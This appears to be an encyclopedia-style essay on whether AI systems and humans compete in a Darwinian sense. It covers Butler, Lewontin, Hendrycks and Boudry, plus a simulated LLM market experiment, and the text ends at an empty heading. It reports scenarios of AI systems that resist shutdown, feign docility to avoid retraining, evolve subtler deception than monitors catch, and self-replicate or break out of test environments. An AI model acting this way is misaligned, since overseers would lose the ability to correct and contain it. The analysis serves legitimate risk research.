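# Darwinian competition between humans and intelligent machines

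## What it means for humans and machines to compete in Darwin's sense

Darwinian competition between humans and intelligent machines is the idea that people and the machines they build may become rival forms of life, with the better adapted displacing the other over time. "Machines" here means AI systems and the computers, robots and factories they run on. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and four years later Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, applied its argument to steam engines and watches.

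### Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

Butler got a copy of Darwin's book shortly after he arrived in the colony. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-replicating machines, reports that in late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue for and against the book in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863, the same paper published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed Cellarius. In it, he described machinery as a new kingdom of nature beside the vegetable and the animal. He traced its descent from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and supposed that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He also identified a vestigial organ in the tobacco pipe, where the little knob under the bowl was all that remained of a broad flat foot that had once kept the hot bowl off the table.

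Butler's main claim was that humans were making their own successors. He predicted that over the ages machines would become the superior race, and man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. But he expected people to go on living, and probably to live better, because their masters would need them to fuel, repair and above all produce machines. Until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, he wrote, they were "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". He thought such organs might come, since people had an interest in building them, and he observed that machinery already helped to make machinery. He ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how far he was joking.

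Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of his satire *Erewhon* (1872), called "The Book of the Machines". The people of Erewhon, an imaginary country, have scrapped every machine in use for less than 271 years, after a professor persuaded them that machines would supplant mankind. The professor answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing to red clover, which cannot reproduce unless a bumblebee carries its pollen. Nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and he argues that machines reproduce through people as clover does through bees. A rival writer in the novel replies that machines are limbs kept outside the body, a passage for which Butler drew on a second newspaper article. If the rival is right, humans and machines hardly compete with each other, because a person and their tools compete as one unit.

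Butler's evidence that machines would become supreme was mostly how fast they were improving compared with animals and plants. This evidence is weak because fast improvement under human direction does not show that machines will take control from humans. The only mechanism he offers is that more and more people spend their lives tending machines.

Butler's remark about reproduction has held up better. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes nearly the same point about current technology: humans decide which AI systems receive computing resources, and hence which lineages grow, at least at first. In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to keep that control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, summarises their advice as centralised human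 control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". They doubt that this control will last by itself. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), which answers the philosopher Maarten Boudry's view that the danger is more distant, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. Copying a program onto an existing computer is still some way short of what Butler had in mind, because people build the computer and supply its electricity.

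### Natural selection

Butler never set out what natural selection requires. The biologist Richard Lewontin did so a century later, in a version that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes as perhaps the most commonly cited. For Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population evolves by natural selection as long as three conditions hold:

1. Variation: its members differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
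2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Differential spread: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.

Nothing in the list mentions genes. Lewontin points out that the resemblance between parent and offspring could just as well come from culture.

Scarcity is not among the three conditions either. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 25. After ten hours the fast strain has doubled 30 times and the slow one 24 times, so a culture that began half and half now holds 64 fast cells for every slow one. All three conditions hold, and selection has cut the slow strain's share of the population from half to about 1.5%. Yet no cell has run short of food, and the slow strain is nearly 17 million times as numerous as when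 it started. A strain can therefore lose share without dying out, and much of the argument about humans and machines depends on which of these outcomes a writer means.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argues that competition will produce selfish AI systems, uses web browsers as an example of Darwinian competition in technology. Browsers differed in their features, each version kept much of the one before, and users downloaded some far more than others. Microsoft's monopoly protected Internet Explorer from competition for years, but the browser fell behind changes in the web, pages broke, and people left it. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022 and put its effort into Edge, which it builds on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. The winning design had spread into a rival's product, much as resistance genes spread between unrelated lineages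 of bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) suggests that AI systems could acquire code in a similar way.

In the browser case, users did the selecting. Butler wrote that usefulness to man played the part among machines in general that natural selection plays among animals and plants. Müller and colleagues call it a "breeder" scenario when humans set the criteria and control the copying. In their "ecosystem" scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and whatever persists and spreads wins. Butler thought human selection was quicker than natural selection. He was wrong to add that natural selection was surer because nature never makes mistakes in the long run. Natural selection has no aim, and most of the species it has produced are extinct.

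### Fitness

Fitness is the expected rate at which a variant spreads in a given environment. The word "expected" excludes luck. If lightning kills the faster of two deer, that does not make the slower one fitter. The definition includes the environment because the same variant can be fit in one place and ordinary in another. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, copy themselves in a test tube. One mutant strand resisted a substance that slows the copying. With that substance in the tube, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only when the substance was present.

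A variant can also win at one level and lose at another. Lewontin reports that in the fungus *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle inherited outside the chromosomes multiplies faster than the normal kind and crowds it out inside the cell. But a fungus left with only the mutant kind dies.

Fitness in Darwin's sense is different from strength, intelligence and moral worth. In the American legend that Hendrycks retells, John Henry is strong enough to beat a steam drill at boring holes in a mountain, but he dies of the effort. Bacteria have survived without intelligence. Hendrycks's example of fitness without worth is Nazism, an idea that spread rapidly and killed millions, including many of the Germans it had promised to exalt. He objects strongly to thinkers who treat whatever evolution produces as progress.

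He is less careful when he compares humans with AI systems directly. He lists AI's advantages, including hardware that runs about a million times faster than neurons and the ability to make perfect copies, and concludes that AIs will be both more capable and more fit than people in every dimension. Perfect copying does affect fitness. Most of the other advantages are about capability, which raises fitness only where it leads to more copies. It often will where buyers pay for capability. But as long as humans do the copying, the outcome depends on what they want copied, and they may make few copies of a brilliant system that nobody trusts.

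### Three contests under one name

Writers on this subject tend to run together three different contests.

AI variants compete with one another for users, copies and computing power, and selection among them shapes what machines are like. Humans are part of the environment in this competition and often do the selecting. One variant can win without humans losing anything. Chrome, for example, displaced Internet Explorer without taking food or land from anyone.

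In Darwin's sense, the human and machine populations compete for resources. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, an article on the work of Müller and colleagues, lists energy, computing power and data as resources both use, and reports the warning that an efficient self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources vital to human survival. Of these, people's lives depend most plainly on energy. At the extreme, such competition ends in competitive exclusion, in which one population disappears because another uses the same limiting resources more effectively. A program can take resources without being good at any job. The Morris worm, a self-copying program that a student released in 1988, did no useful work but clogged thousands of computers on the early internet.

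Competition for economic roles is about who does the work and who gets paid for it. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand. Electronic machines replaced them completely, while the human population kept growing.

Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that natural selection favours AIs over humans. But the history of the human computers shows that losing a role is a loss in the struggle for existence only if it also deprives people of their livelihood or their ability to raise children. That depends as much on wages, ownership and law as on what machines can do.

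The contests can still affect one another. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) combines two of them in a mathematical model, in which the behaviour of AI systems changes human population growth and human responses change how AI systems reproduce. In the model, AI that helps people can win even when helping slows its own immediate reproduction, because systems built on the same technology may fail together and people may then choose to restore the ones that helped them. This advantage can disappear once AI no longer depends on human support. The model shows what can follow from its assumptions, but how well those assumptions describe real AI companies and their customers is an open question.

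### Why this is not natural selection among humans

Biologists usually define evolution as a change in a population's gene pool, as *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) notes. The human gene pool consists of all the gene variants in people who could have children together. A variant that helps its carriers raise more children becomes more common over generations. Machines do not add genes to this pool or remove them from it.

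When two human populations meet and one disappears, some of its genes may survive in the other. Most people outside Africa, for example, carry a little Neanderthal DNA. A human population that lost out to machines would have no way to pass its genes on to them, no matter what the machines had learned from human writing. But machines can alter the environment in which human genes compete. Cattle did this without entering the human gene pool. When herding peoples began to live on milk, the ability to digest it in adulthood spread among them.

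Ecology, which studies how two populations affect each other's numbers, fits competition between humans and machines better than a model of selection within a single population. Lewontin says that his conditions apply to whole populations, species and even communities as well as to individuals, so one could treat humans and machines as two variants in one population and ask which is gaining share. But which has the higher fitness would depend on how machines are counted. A single AI system may run as a million simultaneous copies in a handful of data centres, and it could count as one individual, a million or something in between. Lewontin also remarked in 1970 that biologists had almost no direct evidence for selection on units other than the individual.

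Humans and AI systems also have different origins. Natural selection gave people their hunger, fear and love of their children, while engineers and training gave AI systems whatever they have in place of these. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, contrasts these evolutionary and engineered histories and criticizes much speculation for assuming that advanced AI will behave like an organism.

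### Years, centuries and hundreds of thousands of years

Selection acts over generations, so its speed in years depends on how long a generation lasts. Lewontin gives a formula for a simple case of competition between two types of pollen grain. If the better type leaves *m* copies for every one left by the worse, and nothing opposes the trend, the frequency of the worse type after *t* generations is its starting frequency divided by *m* to the power *t*. In the evening primrose, *m* is 2.7, and the worse type becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. With an advantage of one per cent (*m* = 1.01), a tenfold drop takes about 231 generations. That is about 5,800 years for humans, if a generation lasts 25 years, 116 years for software with two generations a year, and less than eight months for software with a new generation every day.

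Hendrycks imagines millions or even billions of AI generations within one human lifetime. That is a conjecture about software that rewrites itself, and developers of large models still take months to produce each new version. Even so, AI generations are much shorter than human ones. Human genes hardly change over a few years, so the competition that can visibly shift in that time is among AI variants and for jobs. Over centuries, populations could grow or collapse, though people would adapt mainly through culture and institutions. Over hundreds of thousands of years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, more than ten thousand human generations would pass, and neither humans nor machines would necessarily resemble what they are today.

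The questions on each of these scales are which side the conditions favour and what could offset a human disadvantage. Butler thought machines had the advantage because they improved faster and because no jealousy, avarice or ambition would ever disturb them. On this view, human feeling is a handicap. He thought people were protected because machines needed them, but he expected that protection to last only until machines could reproduce on their own.

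## Whether AI systems undergo natural selection

Butler assumed that machines evolve and asked where their evolution would lead. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about whether AI systems evolve by natural selection in any sense that matters, and whether this makes them dangerous. Both sides accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and both think that software copying itself without supervision would be a serious threat. They disagree about the present situation, where companies and their customers decide what gets copied.

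### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, started the current debate. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition between companies and between countries may make selection the dominant force in AI development, whatever the designers intend.
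3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks expects many different AI systems rather than one, because a company, an army and a private user want different things and each will adapt a system to its own needs. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers customise old versions, reuse designs and training data, and imitate their rivals. He adds that resemblance is enough for selection and that nothing has to reproduce. For this he relies on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population:

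*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the value of the trait in each member, *w* is the number of successors that member leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the part of the change due to selection, and it is large when members with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term averages the differences between members and their successors, giving more weight to members with many successors. The formula is true by definition of any population whose later members can be traced to earlier ones, so applying it to AI systems does not show that selection on them is strong.

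Newer work supports Hendrycks on reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) simulates two kinds of unit that never reproduce. The environment produces them at random, and the program removes them all at regular intervals. While a unit exists, it changes the environment so that more of its own kind will appear later, and selection can favour the kind that does this better. A language model trained from scratch on text that earlier models helped to write would be related to those models in a similar way. However, the simulated units never acquire new traits, so the result covers shifts between existing variants but not the gradual development of new ones.

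Hendrycks illustrates competition with a story about delegation. A company whose AI system has written good advertisements for a year stops checking its work, lets it plan whole campaigns, and later gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that insist on human checks lose business. Some companies also loosen their systems' rules from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught", and a system with more options does better on average.

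Hendrycks calls this story speculative. His historical evidence begins with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, whose workings even their makers do not fully understand. This shift did trade transparency for performance, but people chose to make it. Hendrycks also acknowledges that companies and countries could stop the competition if they coordinated on an unprecedented scale.

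He uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and such killings make up about a quarter of cub deaths. He expects several traits to spread among AI systems under many conditions: being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining power. He thinks kinship and reciprocity, which support cooperation among animals, would tie AI systems to one another more than to people.

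This definition is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly, and by that standard a spreadsheet can be selfish too. His list also includes usefulness, which helps a system spread without harming users. His conclusion follows only if the harmful traits on the list outcompete the useful ones. That depends largely on whether the people who choose AI systems can tell which ones are useful and which only seem useful.

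In a 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks for reaching extreme conclusions without a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many. Cowen wanted a model to include people's choices among AI systems and contracts that tie a system's rewards to its results. People copy and recommend the systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and most people do not want ruthless assistants. As for contracts, economic theory holds that an employer can get ideal performance from a worker who is indifferent to risk by letting the worker bear the gains and losses, while a worker who dislikes risk will shirk somewhat. But if AI systems shirked completely, Cowen wrote, people might stop investing in them.

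Cowen's request was reasonable. The 2026 coevolution model, in which people may restore AI systems that helped them, includes something like the human choices he had in mind. His point about contracts is weaker because it assumes the employer can measure everything that matters.

### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this. They use a framework from a 2009 book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions are the features that make a process more or less like textbook natural selection, including how accurately traits are inherited, whether a population has specialised reproductive cells, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather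 than luck.

A process can meet minimal conditions for selection and still be a marginal case. Empires grow at different rates because of differences between them, but they have no clear moment of reproduction. Most computer viruses copy themselves without ever mutating, so selection has no new variants to act on. Boudry and Friederich think AI development differs from the textbook case in several ways:

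| Feature | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected mutations and recombinations | Often large changes that engineers make on purpose |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents, so lineages branch like a tree | Also from rivals' products, so lineages tangle |
| What decides which variants spread | Whatever helps them survive and reproduce | The choices of developers, customers and regulators |

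Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the last row. They report that Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, but point out that the distinction greatly affects which traits spread. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI systems undergo it, then drawing conclusions about selfishness that hold only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses.

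This is a good criticism of the argument as Hendrycks states it, but a process can differ greatly from textbook Darwinism and still be unsafe. Boudry and Friederich say, for instance, that natural selection becomes weaker when traits pass freely between lineages. But bacteria that share resistance genes in this way are harder to control, because they do not have to wait for the right mutations, as Open Forum explains.

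### The comparison with domestication

Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats only partly meet that standard, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think current AI systems are firmly domesticated. Developers decide which systems to build, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving altered copies of itself.

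Domestication can favour the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone or prevent it from breeding. Lewontin's conditions all hold in this case, but aggressive dogs are less fit. Other breeders have selected fighting dogs for aggression, and an army could likewise select AI systems for lethality. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe.

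Unlike a dog, an AI system might also understand how developers choose between systems and pretend to be docile until they had chosen it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with such intentions would already have to be selfish, which threatens to make the argument circular. But selection only makes existing traits more common, so a slightly deceptive system that arose by accident in training would be a normal starting point. Their second reply is stronger. For deception to evolve by natural selection, it would have to build up over many generations of AI systems without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they have seen no compelling reason to expect this.

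Hendrycks could answer that a market has no breeder in charge. Boudry and Friederich respond by citing aviation and nuclear power, which became safer over decades of economic competition because regulators and customers demanded it. Airlines compete on their safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

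Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from industries such as nuclear power and aviation in two respects. AI has so many uses that regulators can hardly foresee every way it might fail, whereas nuclear regulators can concentrate on known faults such as loss of coolant. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft far better than they understand the inside of an AI system. Boudry and Friederich answer that neither difference makes selection blind. They compare AI development to animal and plant breeding, which was not blind even though breeders worked for millennia without knowing about genes and sometimes produced poisonous crops, as happened with potatoes.

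Controlling reproduction does not always prevent unwanted traits. Potato growers had complete control over reproduction and did not want poisonous potatoes, but they got them anyway. Competition does not always correct such faults either. Airline safety improved partly because everyone hears about a crash, whereas customers who cannot see a fault in an AI system have no reason to switch to a safer one.

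Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that go feral. They expect that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection would make the systems domineering and resistant to being switched off.

### Breeders, ecosystems and Tierra

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew much the same distinction in their April 2026 paper, where the breeder scenario corresponds to domestication and the ecosystem scenario to going feral. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* reprints their abstract, which defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution.

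Breeding of this kind is already routine in AI. Since the 1960s, programmers have used genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best and make altered copies of them. Developers now apply similar cycles to prompts and to whole models.

As an example of ecosystem selection, Müller and colleagues cite Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and he released it into computer memory. Random errors altered some of the copies. When the memory filled up, the simulation deleted old programs and those that made mistakes. Ray set no further goal. Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. These parasites took less time to copy because they were shorter. Resistant hosts appeared next, followed by programs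 that exploited the parasites.

Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve in software without anyone wanting it, since nobody had selected for its parasites. But the conditions were very favourable. Ray supplied a program that could already copy itself, in an environment where only copying mattered. The programs also ran on a simulated computer and could not have survived outside it.

Müller and colleagues think some recent techniques are moving towards an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that keeps an archive of AI programming agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. As the agents get better at programming, they get better at improving agents. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests, which are standard programming benchmarks, and that an agent's chance of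 leaving offspring depends largely on its score. He is right about this case, because people still set the standard for success even though the agents can change in open-ended ways.

Müller and colleagues have a stronger argument about what AI breeders select for. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helps a cow or a maize plant escape human control. AI developers select for intelligence. People can control animals partly because people are more intelligent, so AI breeders are "closing the very gap that enables human control", as Boudry quotes from the paper. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* goes further and says that more intelligent systems will be both more able and more likely to deceive people.

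It is less clear that intelligence makes deception more likely. Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. But a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build AI systems that understand their own situation, because these will be more powerful, and the chess comparison has little force for such systems. Intelligence alone may not give a system a reason to escape, but if a system acquired one in some other way, intelligence would make it much harder to contain.

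Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect containment selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a runaway program is spreading across the internet, and each attempt to remove it deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half the copies of a rare variant that hides better. If the survivors multiply again between attempts, each attempt increases the ratio of variant to ordinary copies 50-fold. A variant that started as one copy in a million would outnumber the ordinary copies by about six to one after four attempts. Deleting every copy in the first attempt would prevent this selection.

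Boudry accepts this reasoning and thinks feral AI will probably appear at some point, by accident or through malice. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting down the feral ones. A commenter on his essay pointed out that feral dogs still behave much more like pets than wolves do, since they descend from animals that people bred. Escaped AI systems would similarly start out with the dispositions their developers had given them, though it is uncertain how long these would last under selection.

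The antibiotic argument also applies to systems that never escape. Boudry says that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception lowers a model's fitness. But companies can retrain a deceptive model only when they detect the deception. If they catch only crude deception, they will select for subtle deception, even with full control over which models get copied.

### The exchange of July 2026

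Boudry's essay also appeared in the magazine *Quillette* in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and he condensed it into a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, "Domesticated, not feral". Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July, and Boudry answered their reply in *What Does AI Want?*

The first disagreement is about who counts as a breeder. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, alter and share the models. Müller and colleagues argue that with so many users, hobbyists and competitors selecting models, the result looks more like an ecosystem than a breeding program. A company may select for docility, while a platform that adopts its model may select for holding people's attention, and criminals may select for getting past filters.

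Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people, often without any plan, produced the crop varieties and dog breeds of the Middle Ages. Dogs developed in many directions because people wanted different things from them. He thinks the variety of human tastes likewise makes it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish. If people select AI systems for being addictive, he says the profit motive is to blame, as with cigarettes.

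Selection does not become blind merely because many people are doing the selecting, but Darwin described a case between deliberate breeding and natural selection. In "unconscious selection", people favour certain animals or plants without trying to change the breed. Users of AI systems could have a similar effect. Although their tastes differ, most will keep a system that seems helpful, and few will drop one that is awkward to replace, so thousands of independent choices could push AI systems in the same direction. Calling this breeding does not make it easier to control, because there is no single breeder to persuade or regulate.

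Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to the journal, propose a checklist that would make the distinction measurable. They would assess five properties of an AI system in use:

- whether it can create new copies or instances on its own;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass on;
- whether it has ways of varying them;
- whether rewards, popularity or survival favour some variants over others;
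- what it can reach, such as cloud servers, robots or the internet.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to record each system's lineage, and forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. This approach is more useful than arguing over labels, though they do not say how much of each property would be too much.

Testing is another point of dispute. Müller and colleagues say that people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by what they do rather than by how they work inside, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this is a risk, but says that breeders have always worked this way. However, no breeder has produced a hundred million identical dogs, and people could use a single AI system that many times a day. If the system failed dangerously once in a million uses, a hundred thousand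 tests would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, but in daily use it would fail about a hundred times a day.

Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry denies that current language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing markings does not intend anything, but its genes spread because the markings work. A language model produces deceptive text because it learned from human writing, he says, and its future spread does not depend on whether anyone believes the text. This last claim is doubtful, because Boudry's earlier essay says that pressure from companies, regulators and consumers has made AI systems sycophantic. If people keep using a model because it flatters them, its success does depend on whether they believe the flattery.

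Müller and colleagues argue from the self-copying experiments that the danger is close. They concede that evolution did not produce the ability to self-copy, but say that this ability makes an AI ecosystem possible. Boudry does not discuss these experiments in his reply, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. One of his readers pointed to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that containment can fail, but not that the agents were evolving, which would require them to leave altered successors, some of which spread further than others.

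Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 applied to threats of serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that regulators should plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry replies that precaution has drawbacks too, and blames it for delays to nuclear power, genetically modified crops and a COVID-19 vaccine. He accepts, however, that catastrophic and irreversible risks may justify special rules. This dispute is about how much evidence regulators should wait for and doesn't show whether AI systems are under natural selection.

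### Selection in a simulated market

Most of this debate has relied on analogy, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment. It used populations of 20 agents, all running the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

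Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, the agent instead paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, it produced. Agents that went bankrupt left the population. To replace each one, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The researchers never told the agents or the model doing the rewriting about payments or bankruptcy. The agents had no memory and got no feedback, so they could not have worked out a strategy.

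At the start, the average agent lost more than 200 units a round in either market, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. To break even, it had to be right 80% of the time where mistakes were costly, or use no more than 100 tokens where words were costly. In a third, neutral condition there was no money, and the program replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with altered copies of others, also chosen at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

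| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The most important result is that accuracy fell in the market where tokens cost money. This market selected for short answers, and so against working things out, even though it did not reward wrong answers. The model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, and across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use were positively correlated (0.82). By the end, prompts in this market contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

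Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, where there was no selection, which complicates the other result. Pilgrim and colleagues do not count this rise as significant after correcting for the number of tests (*p* = 0.117), though it passed the usual threshold before the correction (*p* = 0.039). With only ten runs, they cannot rule out that the model tends to rewrite prompts in a way that encourages careful working. In the Price equation, this would be a change in transmission, the last term, rather than an effect of selection. Where wrong answers cost money, the safest measure of selection's effect is therefore the gap between 94% and the neutral condition's 67%, which is significant. Where tokens cost money, selection may have had to overcome a tendency in the opposite direction, so the evidence for it is stronger.

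The experiment weakens the reassurance that Boudry and Friederich draw from domestication, because people controlled all the copying and set every price and still got a trait they had not asked for. It is also a problem for Cowen's contracts, since a buyer who pays for what is easy to measure may get less of what is hard to measure, even from agents that are not trying to cheat.

Pilgrim and colleagues say that low-effort, useless answers resemble selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense. The resemblance is weak, because the simulation contained no customers for the agents to exploit. Real customers who checked the answers would have gone elsewhere, though the researchers note that in some fields people cannot check or do not bother. The simulation also used only one model and one kind of task.

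Other experiments they cite bear more directly on selfishness, with mixed results. Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts, but each agent was revising itself, with no selection among a population. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) did select among agents, which played a game about giving to others. The top half in each of ten generations survived to advise newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and declined with GPT-4o. The study had no neutral condition, so selection may not have caused the changes. Even so, such different results under similar competitive pressure do not fit a general rule that competition makes AI systems selfish.

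By Rana and Singh's checklist, the simulated market had prompts that were passed on, a source of variation, and a pressure that favoured some variants, but its agents could not copy themselves or reach the outside world. For the market to become an ecosystem, a successful agent would have to spend its earnings on computing power and use it to start an altered copy of itself without anyone's approval.

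## Adaptability: how humans and machines cope with change

Darwin never wrote that the species that survives is neither the strongest nor the most intelligent but "the one that is most adaptable to change", though writers on management often credit him with the remark. The biologist Nicholas Matzke traced it to a 1963 article on what American business could learn from Europe, as the Darwin Correspondence Project's *The evolution of a misquotation* recounts. The article's author, Leon Megginson, a professor of management and marketing in Louisiana, summarised *On the Origin of Species* as teaching that "the species that survives is the one that is able best to adapt". Someone later reworded this paraphrase and presented it as Darwin's own words. The California Academy of Sciences put the misquotation in the stone floor of its headquarters under Darwin's name, and later removed the name.

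The saying confuses adaptation with adaptability. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised fitness in a past environment. Adaptability is the ability to keep functioning when the environment changes. Natural selection cannot prepare a species for conditions its ancestors never met, and in a stable environment it can make a species less adaptable. For example, fish that colonised dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, which saves energy but would put them at a disadvantage if they returned to the light.

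The saying is closer to the truth when the environment keeps changing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a simple model in which every member of a population chooses one of two actions. In each generation, one action succeeds and everyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. Suppose the first action succeeds 60% of the time. If all members of a lineage choose it, each has the best odds of reproducing, but the lineage has only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten generations because it dies out the first time the other action succeeds. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 60% of its members choose the first action and 40% the second. It copes with change because its members behave differently from one another, although no individual adjusts its behavior.

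### Four routes

A population can cope with change in four ways. Individuals can learn from their own experience. They can also learn from others and pass the knowledge on, which is culture. Someone can redesign a tool, an institution, a program or a body. The fourth and usually slowest way is selection, in which the population's inherited make-up changes as some variants reproduce more than others. In humans this is genetic evolution, and its nearest equivalent in machines is selection among versions of code, weights and prompts.

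| Route | Humans | Machines in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual learning | Continues throughout life and changes the brain | Works well within a task, but the weights of a deployed model usually stay fixed |
| Culture | Teaching, imitation, writing and institutions | Training on text by people and other models, shared code and weights, messages between agents |
| Redesign | Fast for tools and institutions, very limited for bodies | Possible for every part, with human engineers still in charge of most of it |
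| Genetic evolution or its equivalent | Generations of 25 to 30 years | Generations of minutes to months, mostly under breeder selection |

Humans and machines differ most in how far they can be redesigned. Although people alter almost everything around them, they can hardly alter themselves. Doctors can now edit a patient's blood stem cells to treat sickle-cell disease, for example, but the patient's children do not inherit the change. Engineers, by contrast, can alter any part of a machine, including the part that learns.

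### How long selection takes

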